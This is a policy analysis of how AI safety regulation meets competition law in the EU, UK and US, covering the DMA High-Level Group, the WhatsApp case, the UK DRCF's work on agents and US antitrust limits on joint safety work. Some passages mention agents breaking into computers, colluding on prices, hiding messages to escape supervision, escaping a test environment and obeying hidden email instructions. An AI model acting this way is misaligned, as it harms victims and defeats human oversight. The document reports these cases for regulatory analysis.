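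The answers could also help competition officials. If a company responded to an incident by restricting outside developers' access to its agents, DG COMP might want to know whether the company restricted its own products in the same way. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the victim of one of the attacks, and what the Office learns about the platform's security could help an authority decide which models Nvidia should have to host.

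### The High-Level Group's paper on AI

The High-Level Group, which advises the Commission on the DMA, began to map overlaps like these in 2025. Its AI sub-group met for the second time on 10 April. The Commission presented a discussion paper on how open and fair AI markets were, and invited members to point out problems it had missed, overlaps between their laws, unclear definitions, and rules that might burden small companies or discourage innovation.

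Their contributions became the DMA High Level Group's *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*. The group endorsed it on 12 December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Fifth meeting of the Digital Markets Act High-Level Group* (2025). Denmark's competition and consumer authority, Konkurrence- og Forbrugerstyrelsen, published a summary in September 2026, *Kunstig intelligens og samspillet mellem EU’s digitale regler* (2026), which can make the paper seem newer than it is.

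The members worry most about gatekeepers' control of cloud computing, of the services through which people find AI products, and of data about how people use those products. They list four main areas where laws overlap:

- **AI in gatekeepers' services.** The DMA and competition law may both apply to the same AI feature.
- **Moving data between services.** The DMA, the GDPR, the Data Act and consumer law all help people take their data to a competitor.
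- **Manipulative design.** Several laws restrict it. The AI Act bans AI that manipulates people subliminally or exploits their age, disability or poverty.
- **Transparency.** Different laws require labels on deepfakes, explanations of automated decisions, and information about adverts.

The paper's examples from the AI Act are about manipulation and transparency. The members do not discuss the Act's rules on severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. They also do not discuss what to do if a gatekeeper claims that opening its service to rivals would create such a risk. This is probably because AI regulators have no seat in the group.

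The main conflict they discuss is that the DMA makes gatekeepers share more data, while the GDPR requires companies to process as little personal data as they can. The Danish summary adds that data sharing can also lead to illegal exchanges of information between competitors. AI companies face a similar legal risk when they warn each other about faults in their models.

The members also count inconsistent terms for AI across EU laws among the most pressing problems. They suggest a shared definition of AI services and components, and want to know how far the DMA covers AI services. An analysis of the paper on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, gives the example of chatbots. If a chatbot counts as a search engine under the DMA, its maker may be able to demand search data from Google. Under the AI Act, the same chatbot is an AI system. Two authorities could therefore investigate the same product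 and disagree about what it consists of, for example whether the underlying model is part of the chatbot or a separate service.

The members end by proposing that authorities cooperate more closely, including on enforcement. They cite the ruling in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, which already requires some cooperation in individual cases. The copies differ on how much the members promised. In the copy with a Commission registration stamp of 17 December, the aim is to "establish mechanisms of effective cooperation". In the copy on the Danish authority's website, the DMA High Level Group wants to "explore possible mechanisms". The Commission's announcement also uses the word "explore", so the members probably agreed only to look into the idea. They asked the sub-group to continue its work.

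At their next meeting, in March 2026, members exchanged updates on DMA enforcement in AI and cloud services and discussed how to make better use of national authorities' expertise. The European Commission's *Sixth meeting of the Digital Markets Act High-Level Group* (2026) does not mention any new mechanism. Any mechanism the group does create would probably focus on gatekeepers, since the proposal is about how the DMA interacts with other laws. It might do little about a developer that is not a gatekeeper, however dangerous its models are.

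### The WhatsApp case

Until October 2025, AI companies could offer their assistants inside WhatsApp through the tools that its owner, Meta, provides for businesses. Meta then changed its terms to exclude companies whose main product was an AI assistant. A hotel could still use AI to answer its guests. General assistants such as ChatGPT had to leave by January 2026, but Meta's own assistant stayed.

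The Commission opened an investigation into Meta on 4 December 2025 under ordinary competition law, not the DMA. In June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore access for rival assistants while the investigation continued. To issue such a temporary order, the Commission needs evidence of a likely breach and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition.

Meta said that it had built the tools to let businesses talk to their customers, and that chatbots strained its systems. It also pointed out that people could reach AI assistants in many other ways, such as through app stores. It did not publicly argue that rival assistants were dangerous or threatened users' security.

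The argument about strain comes closest to a safety defence. In the Android Auto case, the Court of Justice accepted that a company can refuse access to protect its platform, and overloading a messaging service might count as a threat to the platform. But DG COMP could check this without AI safety testers, by asking Meta how many messages the assistants generate and what the extra capacity would cost. Meta also weakened the argument in March 2026 by offering to readmit rival assistants for a fee.

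The AI Office had no visible part in the case. It may have commented on the draft order through the Commission's internal consultation, which is not public. Competition law requires the Commission to consult a committee of national competition authorities before issuing such an order, but it does not require the Commission to consult the Office or any national AI authority. The Office was also in a weak position to help in June, because it could not yet use its powers to demand information from model developers.

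Since nobody publicly claimed that the assistants were unsafe, the case is weak evidence of how the Commission would handle a real conflict between safety and access. A safety body might still have questioned the order, for example because an assistant in a messaging app can reach children and a stranger's message could contain hidden instructions for it. Under the amended Article 75, the Office supervises Meta's assistant and ChatGPT because each runs on its developer's own model. A national authority may supervise a start-up's assistant that runs on another company's model. DG COMP might therefore have to ask several supervisors before adding safety conditions to such an order.

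Competition authorities coordinated more visibly with each other. Italy's authority had been investigating Meta since July 2025 and issued its own temporary order that December. The Commission initially left Italy out of its investigation so that the two cases would not overlap.

### How Germany, Ireland and Italy divide the work

In a February 2026 bill, the German government chose the Bundesnetzagentur as the main market surveillance authority for AI. This agency regulates telecoms, energy and post, and has long worked with the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority. Under telecoms law, it needs the Bundeskartellamt's agreement when it defines a market and decides which companies have significant power there, but this requirement does not cover AI inspections.

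In Germany, the law that lets the Bundeskartellamt exchange trade secrets with data protection authorities also covers regulators like the Bundesnetzagentur, and lets each authority use the information in its own cases. If this applied to AI inspections, an inspector who noticed the pattern in Linden's scores could send the data to the Bundeskartellamt the same week. Linden might object that the Bundesnetzagentur does not count as a regulator under this law when it checks AI products, or that the AI Act's confidentiality rules take priority.

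The Irish government divided the work among more than a dozen existing bodies, including its competition authority, the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC). The CCPC also enforces consumer law and checks the safety of products such as toys, so a product inspector who finds something suspicious in an AI toy may work in the same building as a competition official. Confidentiality rules still limit what that official can do with the finding. Other Irish bodies supervise most other kinds of AI, so the CCPC would depend on their reports.

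Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. When the AI Office asks one of them about an AI system, an Irish market surveillance authority must receive a copy of the request. The copy could give Ireland's competition authority, the CCPC, an early warning, but only if the CCPC receives it too.

In Italy, a law of September 2025 made the National Cybersecurity Agency responsible for market surveillance and put financial regulators in charge of their own sector. A committee of the heads of the cybersecurity agency, the agency for digital public services and the government's digital department coordinates the work. The competition authority is not a member, but the two agencies have a general duty to coordinate with independent authorities.

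If Meta had claimed that rival assistants could spread malicious software, Italy's competition authority could have asked the national cybersecurity agency, which has the right expertise and is also the country's AI supervisor. But the agency works under the prime minister, while the competition authority is independent, so competition officials would have needed to treat the agency's answer as advice and make the decision themselves.

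### No public reports under Article 74(2)

No market surveillance authority appears to have published a report to competition authorities under Article 74(2). The duty has applied only since August 2026 and the report is annual, so the first may not arrive until 2027. The reports may also stay confidential, since the Act does not require authorities to publish them. In November 2026, members of the AI Board, which represents the member states, compared experiences of market surveillance and prohibited uses of AI. Uuk's account of the meeting does not mention competition.

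The first reports may not contain much. The amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices to 2 August 2028. Until then, inspectors can enforce the bans and the transparency rules, but they have little reason to examine a tool like Linden's in depth. Competition authorities may have to wait until 2028 or later for reports based on in-depth inspections.

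By then, the AI Office will be supervising many of the systems that matter most to them, but the amendments leave unclear whether it has to report. Article 75a still mentions only "powers", but the preamble refers to "powers and responsibilities", which supports the view that the Office has to do everything a national authority does. Judges can use a preamble to interpret an unclear article, but it cannot create a duty on its own.

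This is harder to resolve because the Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. The Office could argue that reporting under Article 74(2) is one of those purposes because the Act provides for it, but a company under investigation would answer that a competition case falls outside them. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty without a new law by publishing a policy on what the Office will tell DG COMP and national competition authorities, and when.

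## 2025–2026: British regulators coordinate on AI agents

In April 2025 Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) promised to study AI agents, which can do tasks such as booking a trip or paying a bill for someone. Its four members, the CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom, published a joint paper on agents in March 2026. They wrote to ministers on 16 November, eight days before Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain. The regulators worked closely on consumer protection but left open what to do when competition and safety conflict. The AI Security Institute had no visible part in the project.

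### The 2025/26 workplan

The DRCF had asked the public what it should work on and received 47 responses, about half from industry. Several respondents suggested AI agents. In its *2025/26 Workplan* (2025), the DRCF's members agreed to examine how agents might develop and what this would mean for regulators and companies, and to publish something in 2026.

The regulators made a more ambitious promise about AI in general. They said they would learn how each other's rules apply to it and "identify and resolve any points of conflict", although the forum still could not impose a solution.

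The CMA also met the other three regulators regularly to discuss issues that might affect its new digital markets cases. It worked with Ofcom on news in its investigation of Google's search engine, and with the FCA on digital wallets in its investigations of Apple's and Google's phone software. Unlike the agents project, which was research, this work informed decisions about particular companies.

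### The push for growth

Ministers were pressing regulators to help the economy grow. In January 2025 the government replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. In May it issued a new "strategic steer", a non-binding statement of priorities, asking the CMA to support growth and investment and to act quickly, predictably and proportionately.

Other DRCF members came under similar pressure. Ministers sent a request on AI to 19 regulators, including the CMA, FCA and ICO, and wanted yearly progress reports, according to DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*. They asked the regulators to explain how existing rules apply to AI and to make sure that their approval procedures suited AI products, MLex reported in *UK data, competition, financial watchdogs asked to publish AI guidance* (2026). Kendall and Kyle (2026), the technology and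 business secretaries, wrote in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* that regulators had made progress in putting growth at the heart of their work and had to keep up the momentum.

The pressure shows most clearly in how the regulators presented their joint work. The workplan put AI under "Unlocking innovation and economic growth", and fraud and manipulative design under "Protecting people online". In the foreword, Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive and the DRCF's chair that year, promised to help the government deliver its policy objectives. In the March 2026 paper, the CMA described growth as the end goal of promoting competition and protecting consumers.

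The regulators still wrote at length about price-fixing by agents, manipulation and dependence on one supplier, so ministers do not appear to have stopped them from discussing risks. But they did not ask for new legal duties on AI developers, which would have been hard to reconcile with the government's message.

### What companies told the regulators

The DRCF consulted on AI agents from 10 October to 6 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum closes consultation*. In its *Call for Views*, the DRCF invited responses from developers, companies that use agents, lawyers, academics and campaigners. It ran the consultation through its new Thematic Innovation Hub, which brings people together around one topic. The earlier AI and Digital Hub had answered individual companies' questions, and the DRCF published its lessons from that trial on the day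 the consultation opened.

Companies told the DRCF that data protection rules were time-consuming to work through, and that small firms and sole traders especially needed clearer guidance. Some respondents wanted the regulators to examine the responsibilities of the underlying models' developers, including for fraud. Industry respondents said nobody could realistically monitor every step when several agents work together, and suggested that regulators focus on the results.

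The law firm Wiggin reports that the DRCF also saw agents developing faster than people could check them, and concluded that, for safety, developers could release new abilities in stages and monitor each one. None of the four regulators has a general power to require this. Competition law would require rival developers to plan the stages separately.

### The March 2026 paper

The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) sorts AI services into five levels of autonomy.

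| Level | What the AI does | DRCF's view in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Does one thing when asked, such as summarising a document | In use |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps and suggests what to do next, but leaves the action to the user | In use |
| Operator | Completes a limited task once the user authorises it, such as submitting an expense claim | In use |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates longer pieces of work, and asks for approval of important decisions | Mostly theoretical |
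| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | Mostly theoretical |

The last two entries soon looked out of date, because by October 2026 the EU's AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organisations' computers.

The step from assistant to operator matters most for consumer law. A person who shops with an assistant still sees the price, accepts the terms and pays. An operator can do all this within seconds and share the person's data with a courier at the same time. The regulators worry that people may not understand what they have agreed to, or know when the agent will ask for their agreement again.

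To show how their work overlaps, the regulators imagine a large retailer whose AI assistant recommends products, arranges deliveries and gives refunds.

| Regulator | What could involve it | What it would expect |
|---|---|---|
| ICO | The assistant decides by itself who gets credit or a discount | Real human involvement in significant decisions, and clear information about the use of personal data |
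| FCA | The assistant recommends store credit or insurance | Authorisation if the service needs it, and good outcomes for customers |
| Ofcom | The assistant searches several websites | An assessment of the risk that users will see illegal content or content that harms children |
| CMA | The assistant obstructs refunds, steers people away from rivals' offers or helps competitors coordinate | Compliance with consumer and competition law |

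The example has a small inconsistency. The regulators first say that the assistant does not offer general comparisons with other shops, but Ofcom's part depends on the assistant collecting information from other shops' websites. A retailer could make the same mistake by adding a price comparison to help customers, without noticing that this might turn its assistant into a search service under the Online Safety Act.

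All four regulators agreed that existing law applies to agents and that a company remains responsible for what its agent does. They wanted companies to limit the data an agent can access, keep records of its actions, and decide in advance when the agent must ask a person for approval. They also suggested telling users about commercial deals that could influence an agent's choices. None of this created a new obligation, and the DRCF stressed that the paper did not represent any member's policy.

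### Conflicts the paper leaves open

The regulators held a workshop to look for places where their rules could support each other or clash. Experts from all four regulators discussed how their work would change under four scenarios that the ICO had already written for its own report on agents. In these scenarios, agents were either simple or highly capable, and either rare or common. The published paper describes this method but does not list the clashes the regulators found or explain how they would resolve them.

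One likely clash is over connecting agents to other services. The regulators think shared technical standards, which let an agent work with many companies' software, could keep customers from becoming tied to one supplier. In another chapter, they warn that more connections between agents could give attackers more ways in, but they do not weigh this risk against the benefit. Rowan, the hypothetical phone company that blocked rival assistants, would cite the security risk in its defence, and the CMA would still have to decide by itself whether that risk justified the restriction.

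Personal data raises a similar problem. Many respondents said people must be able to take their data to a new agent, because otherwise the few companies that already hold it could dominate the market. But data protection law requires each agent to use only the data it needs. A customer who changes agents may want to transfer ten years of emails, even though the new agent needs only last month's to book a hotel.

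The chapter on collusion comes closest to AI safety research. In experiments, agents that set prices learned to keep them above the competitive level without being told to, and other agents divided markets among themselves. All these results come from simulations, so the regulators treat them as early evidence. They also cite research in which AI systems learned to hide messages in ordinary text. Agents could use such messages to fix prices, which would worry a competition authority, or to escape human supervision, which would worry a safety body. The same tests could help both, but the regulators do not mention the AI Security Institute.

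The ICO, FCA and Ofcom base their security requirements partly on guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is not a DRCF member. They could use the Institute's research in the same way without making it a member.

The regulators deliberately left out wider social and environmental risks that fall outside their remits. If a personal agent read an email with hidden instructions and sent £900 to a thief, the ICO could ask whether the developer had protected the user's data, the FCA could look at the payment, and the CMA could check whether the developer had misled customers about the risk. But none of them is responsible for testing how vulnerable the underlying model is to such instructions, or for making its developer fix the model for every product that uses it.

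*The future of agentic AI*, an outside analysis by Digital Watch, says that British regulators mostly act after harm has happened, which may not be enough if companies deploy unreliable agents everywhere. But it also warns that countries with a single AI authority may face gaps where AI law meets consumer, financial or competition law. The DRCF was designed to find gaps of this kind.

### The CMA's guidance on agents

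The CMA published its own guidance for businesses in March 2026, along with a research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers*. According to the guidance, consumer law applies in the same way whether a person or an AI agent deals with the customer, so a company is responsible if its agent wrongly refuses a refund. Under the guidance, companies should be open about their use of agents, train and monitor them carefully, and correct problems.

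Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide, without going to court, that a company has broken consumer law, fine it and order it to compensate customers. This gives the CMA more influence over the safety of AI products than its competition powers do, though mainly for the people who buy and use them. If criminals used an agent to defraud strangers, the victims would not be the developer's customers, and consumer law would protect them much less.

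### From research to a letter to ministers

The DRCF (2026) published its workplan for 2026/27 on 27 April. On AI, it committed mainly to researching how consumers see the risks and reviewing the measures regulators can use to manage them. It also promised a Research Lab to coordinate its members' research. MLex's *Fast-moving AI set as priority for UK cross-agency regulatory oversight* (2026) reported that the DRCF's stated priority for AI was "generating cross-cutting insights" to inform its approach. The March paper adds plans to study consumer robots and how people will interact with digital services.

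In June the DRCF asked for evidence on which risks consumers would accept in exchange for AI's benefits. It also asked which tools could make those risks tolerable without holding back AI or economic growth too much, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF publishes call for input in relation to consumer interest and AI* (2026). The second part of the consultation ended on 2 September.

By then large companies were preparing to offer personal agents in Britain, and the regulators turned from research to specific products. In October the ICO reported that ten AI developers had changed how they handle data, and it began to focus on agents. "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance," an ICO official said (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). On 30 October the four regulators issued a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents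 and how the regulators would work together (DRCF, 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*).

The letter of 16 November went to the Chancellor, the business and digital secretaries and the Minister for AI. The DRCF (2026) describes it as an update on the regulators' joint work and on what they expect of companies that launch agents. The regulators wanted companies to approach them "early and openly", and complained that some had not done so consistently with all the relevant ones. A company that talks to the ICO about data but not to the FCA about payments can leave the FCA with little time before the launch.

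The complaint also shows that the forum can ask companies to come forward but can't make them announce a product in advance or delay a launch. A regulator that wanted to stop an agent would have to use its own powers.

In *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the Government Digital Service, welcomed the regulators' letter but criticised the government. He pointed out that no senior minister or official had published a position on agents that use public services on people's behalf. An agent might make a mistake in a benefits claim, for example, and leave someone without money for rent. The DRCF's members mainly deal with companies and their customers, so ministers would have to write most of the rules for such agents.

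### The launch of Muse

Meta told the CMA about its plans several weeks before launching Muse on 24 November. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) wrote that the two had discussed consumer law and that Meta had changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer. The CMA did not say which terms had changed. It was still talking to Meta and planned to watch how Muse worked in practice.

The CMA expects companies like Meta to explain an agent's risks as well as its benefits, and to let people easily control what it can access and do. The terms have to match the advertising, and customers should know beforehand if they will be responsible when something goes wrong. The CMA also wrote that suppliers must make their customers' safety and security central to the design.

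The four regulators used the launch to collect evidence together. They set up a single online form where people can report consumer rights, privacy or payment problems with Muse or other agents without needing to know which regulator is responsible. The CMA and ICO also published joint advice, including to start with the most limited settings and to check whether a permission covers one task or continues afterwards.

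The statement covers only consumer protection. It does not discuss whether Meta might give Muse better access to Meta's services than it gives to other companies' agents. That issue had already come up in the EU, where the European Commission ordered Meta in June to let rival assistants back into WhatsApp. If Meta restricted other agents and said they were unsafe, the CMA would face the conflict that the March paper left unresolved.

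Six days after the launch, the FCA gave financial firms examples of good and poor practice with agents and stressed that agents need clear limits, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026). An insurer that lets an agent renew policies now has to read the FCA's examples, the CMA's guidance and the ICO's rules together.

### How well the forum has met its aims

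The DRCF's main goals are to make digital regulation more coherent, work together on shared problems, and build its members' expertise. In the agents project, the regulators worked together well. They published the paper they had promised on time and had a common position before Muse arrived. In October and November 2026 they agreed on a statement, a letter and a shared form.

It is harder to tell whether regulation has become more coherent. The DRCF's *Annual Reports* page lists papers, events and the first series of the Thematic Innovation Hub among the achievements of 2025/26, much as the forum's early reports did. These are useful, but they don't show whether companies now get consistent answers. The consultants' evaluation of the AI and Digital Hub covered one small service, so it provides little evidence about the forum as a whole. The DRCF also received £800,000 to build a single online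 library of digital regulation, according to its *News & Events* page. A library can help companies find the rules, but it can't resolve conflicts between them.

The change in Meta's terms is the clearest practical result, but the CMA could have obtained it without the forum. The forum probably helped the regulators avoid contradicting each other.

Critics have long objected that the DRCF cannot settle disputes, which is why in 2021 a House of Lords committee wanted regulators to have legal duties to cooperate. The regulators reply that a voluntary forum lets them handle overlaps and stay independent, and that existing law can adapt to agents. Muse partly supports this reply, because the four regulators wanted much the same things from Meta. But it was an easy test, since clear terms and user control help with consumer protection, privacy and payments alike. A dispute over whether Meta must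 open its services to a less secure rival would be much harder to resolve.

Another weakness is that the AI Security Institute has no seat on the DRCF. The DRCF now meets 13 other regulators every quarter, but there is no sign of a partnership with the Institute in the agents project. Full membership could make developers less willing to volunteer their models for testing, so a written agreement between the Institute and the CMA would be less risky.

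### Plans for legislation and a Cabinet committee

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 planned binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by early December 2026. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for one. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

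The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Ministers do not appear to have tasked the committee, or any future bill, with coordinating AI safety work with the CMA.

The committee's members could still agree that the Institute should advise the CMA when a company defends a restriction on safety grounds, and they could pay for the extra staff. They could not decide the case, because the CMA investigates independently of ministers. A bill could go further by adding the Institute to the five bodies that the CMA already has to consult on some digital markets decisions. It could also create an information gateway between the Institute and the CMA.

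## 2020–August 2026: American antitrust law and safety cooperation between AI companies

American antitrust law lets rival AI companies do a lot of safety work together, but an agreement to hold back their models could be a crime. Since 2020 researchers have warned that uncertainty about what the law allows discourages useful cooperation. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and were still working on a replacement in July 2026. That month two senators introduced a bill to protect some kinds of safety cooperation, including agreed delays. The bill gives no role to the FTC or CAISI, the government's AI testing unit.

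### Three agencies and no forum

The FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division can both bring civil antitrust cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. The two agencies agree on which of them will handle each matter. In 2024, according to press reports, the Justice Department took matters involving Nvidia, and the FTC took those involving Microsoft and OpenAI. The FTC can also study a market without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It studied the partnerships between the largest cloud companies and AI developers in this way, and published its staff's report in January 2025 (FTC, 2025).

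CAISI has no part in antitrust enforcement, so although it can tell a company that a model gives hackers useful help, it cannot give companies permission to respond to the problem together. The three bodies do not appear to have a standing forum like Britain's DRCF, or a public memorandum on how to consult each other.

The White House can settle disputes between federal agencies, and it has more influence over the FTC than it used to. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. But a common position imposed by the president would not bind state attorneys general, who can also sue, or the businesses and individuals who bring most American antitrust suits (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Private plaintiffs who win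 normally receive three times their losses.

### The 2023 order and the withdrawn guidelines

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered both safety testing and competition. It directed agencies to promote competition in AI and to watch for companies that use their control of chips, computing power or data against rivals. It also encouraged the FTC to use its existing powers, including rulemaking, to keep AI markets fair.

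The order set up a White House council on AI but did not require safety testers and antitrust officials to consult each other. The attorney general and the commerce secretary, whose department includes NIST, had seats on the council, and the FTC's chair could attend by invitation. The council might have become a place to discuss conflicts between safety and competition, but it covered all of AI policy, and its members were cabinet secretaries rather than the people who test models or investigate companies.

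President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The FTC kept its powers, which come from statutes, but was no longer instructed to give AI markets special attention. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation.

By then companies had also lost the main official guide to working with competitors. The FTC and the Justice Department had issued guidelines in 2000 explaining how they would judge joint projects. They withdrew them on 11 December 2024, after a 3–2 vote at the FTC, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). The agencies said in *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) that the guidelines did not reflect newer court decisions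 or address technologies such as AI. They advised companies to read the statutes and case law instead.

The guidelines had included "safety zones", in which the agencies would normally presume that a project was lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20 percent. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could replace it. Neither would have helped the leading AI companies much, because a project that included most of them would probably be too large. In a passage that would have been more useful to them, the agencies had promised to consider the benefits of any restriction that a genuine joint project reasonably needed, even if that kind of restriction is usually illegal.

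In February 2026 the agencies, under new leadership, asked the public what new guidance should cover. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that their predecessors had left millions of businesses "in the dark", according to the Justice Department. Comments closed on 24 April. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that RAND and several other research organisations asked for guidance on AI security. The agencies were still revising the guidelines when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) polled antitrust experts about them in July.

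### How courts judge an agreement between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts have read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. A judge considers up to three questions to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

1. **Did the companies agree?** A company may decide alone to delay a product, even if it expects rivals to do the same. An informal understanding can count as an agreement, so leaving out a written contract does not protect anyone.
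2. **Is the agreement illegal in itself?** Courts call this "per se" illegality. It normally covers agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The judge does not listen to the companies' reasons. The Justice Department can prosecute such agreements, with up to ten years in prison for individuals.
3. **If not, does it harm competition overall?** This test is the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show harm to competition. The companies can then point to benefits for competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that they could have achieved these in a less restrictive way.

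*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes safety hard to fit into the third question. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and make bridges and buildings less safe.

The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that under the rule of reason, judges ask whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the public. Congress had already decided that it was, and only Congress could make an exception. In 1986 the Court used the same reasoning against dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, supposedly to protect patients.

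These rulings do not forbid rivals from working together on safety. A joint project can make products safer without suppressing competition, and companies can cite a safer product as a benefit if the project helps them offer one. But they cannot argue that customers are better off because the companies stopped competing. In a November 2026 survey reported by Bologa, one antitrust expert thought the 1978 ruling arguably prevents the agencies, too, from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, and that the agencies lack the expertise to do so.

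This limits what CAISI could contribute to a case. Even if its testers could prove that a delay would prevent serious cyberattacks, a judge could still find that evidence irrelevant. Their work would be more useful for narrower questions, such as whether a joint safeguard works or whether a milder restriction would have been enough.

### Sharing an incident report

An AI agent at Alder, the hypothetical developer that cut off Birch, escapes from a test environment through a flaw in widely used software. Alder's engineers send a technical report to Maple, a rival that uses the same software, and Maple fixes the flaw.

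A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and find no violation. Maple does not learn from the report what Alder will charge or when it will launch anything, and the two companies compete as hard as before. In 2014 the Justice Department and FTC likewise said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, partly because the information is so technical. They repeated this when they withdrew the guidelines. The 2014 statement probably covers a report of a software flaw, but it might not cover a report that a model deceived its testers.

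Commercial details can make the report risky. If an engineer adds that the incident will delay Alder's next launch from March to June, Maple learns that it can take more time over its own model. Alder could avoid this by having a lawyer remove launch dates, prices and customers' names before it sends the report. This review would delay the report, which may be a problem if other companies' agents can escape in the same way.

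The risk also increases when companies discuss what to do with the information. In "distillation" attacks, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a cheaper copy. Alder and Maple could probably compare technical signs of such attacks, but if they agreed to cut off the same customer, that customer might accuse them of a boycott.

Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Just Security, he testified that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. The law has not stopped all cooperation. The forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and later that year OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models.

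### Adopting a common test

Alder and Maple now want to use the same test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Customers could compare the results, and smaller developers would not have to design their own test. Courts usually judge technical standards under the rule of reason because of benefits like these.

But companies have also used safety standards against competitors. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit, and they narrowly won. A plastic conduit maker sued one of them and won, and the Supreme Court upheld that result in 1988. The safety of plastic conduit was a legitimate question, but the steel companies had decided it by recruiting voters.

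Alder and Maple's AI test could be unfair in a less obvious way if it failed every open model because users can strip out its safeguards. Failing a very dangerous model might be right, but the rule would also remove competitors who give their models away. The test would be easier to defend if developers of open models helped write it and could appeal the result. CAISI could check whether the test measures the danger it is meant to. CAISI's approval would be useful evidence, but it would not make an anticompetitive standard legal.

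The antitrust risk depends largely on how Alder and Maple respond when a model fails. If they publish the score and each decides separately what to do, they take little risk. If they ask cloud companies not to host any model that fails, they may be organising a boycott. If they promise each other not to release such a model, they have agreed to limit output.

### Agreeing to delay a release

Finally, Alder and Maple agree not to release their next models for three months, so that both can finish their safety tests. Courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to keep products off the market as illegal in itself.

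The companies' lawyers could reply that judges have too little experience with AI safety agreements to condemn one without examining it closely. Courts have sometimes accepted this kind of argument. But under the rule of reason, the companies would still have to show that the agreement benefits competition, and arguing that continued competition would have led them to release worse models is close to the engineers' argument that the Supreme Court rejected in 1978.

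In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and other developers should stop work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. Felstead discusses several ways to organise such a pause, based on their paper.

| Arrangement | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
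| Voluntary pause | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to pause if one party's model fails | Considerable; courts may treat it as illegal in itself |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them all to pause if one model fails | It may work like a joint limit on output, though independent and objective tests would help the companies' case |
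| Legal requirement | A law or regulation makes companies pause | Obeying it does not break antitrust law |

An AI company may announce that it is voluntarily delaying a model, and a competitor may then decide to do the same. But if the first company announces that it will wait only if its competitor does, the FTC could treat the announcement as an invitation to collude, which the agency can challenge even if the competitor never replies.

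Companies could also face antitrust risk if they agree to give the government more time for testing. In June 2026 President Trump asked for voluntary access to top models up to 30 days before release. Just Security points out that several companies might be willing to give more than 30 days, but only if their rivals did too. If they agreed on 90 days, a court could treat that as an agreement to delay releases. CAISI could ask each company separately, but it cannot protect them from a lawsuit if their promises depend on each other.

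Agreements between competitors to delay can harm safety as well as raise prices, which gives antitrust law some reason to be suspicious of them. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting that they had. If AI companies agreed to wait for each other, a company developing a better safeguard might have less reason to finish it quickly.

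### Getting an answer beforehand

A company can ask the antitrust agencies about a plan before carrying it out. It can also use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 (NCRPA), which reduces the legal risk of joint research and standard setting.

| Route | Time | Protection from the agencies | Protection from private suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter from the Justice Department | Often months | In practice, no prosecution for the conduct described | None, though the letter may persuade a judge |
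| FTC advisory opinion | Often months | The FTC normally will not act against a company that relied on the commissioners' opinion in good faith | None |
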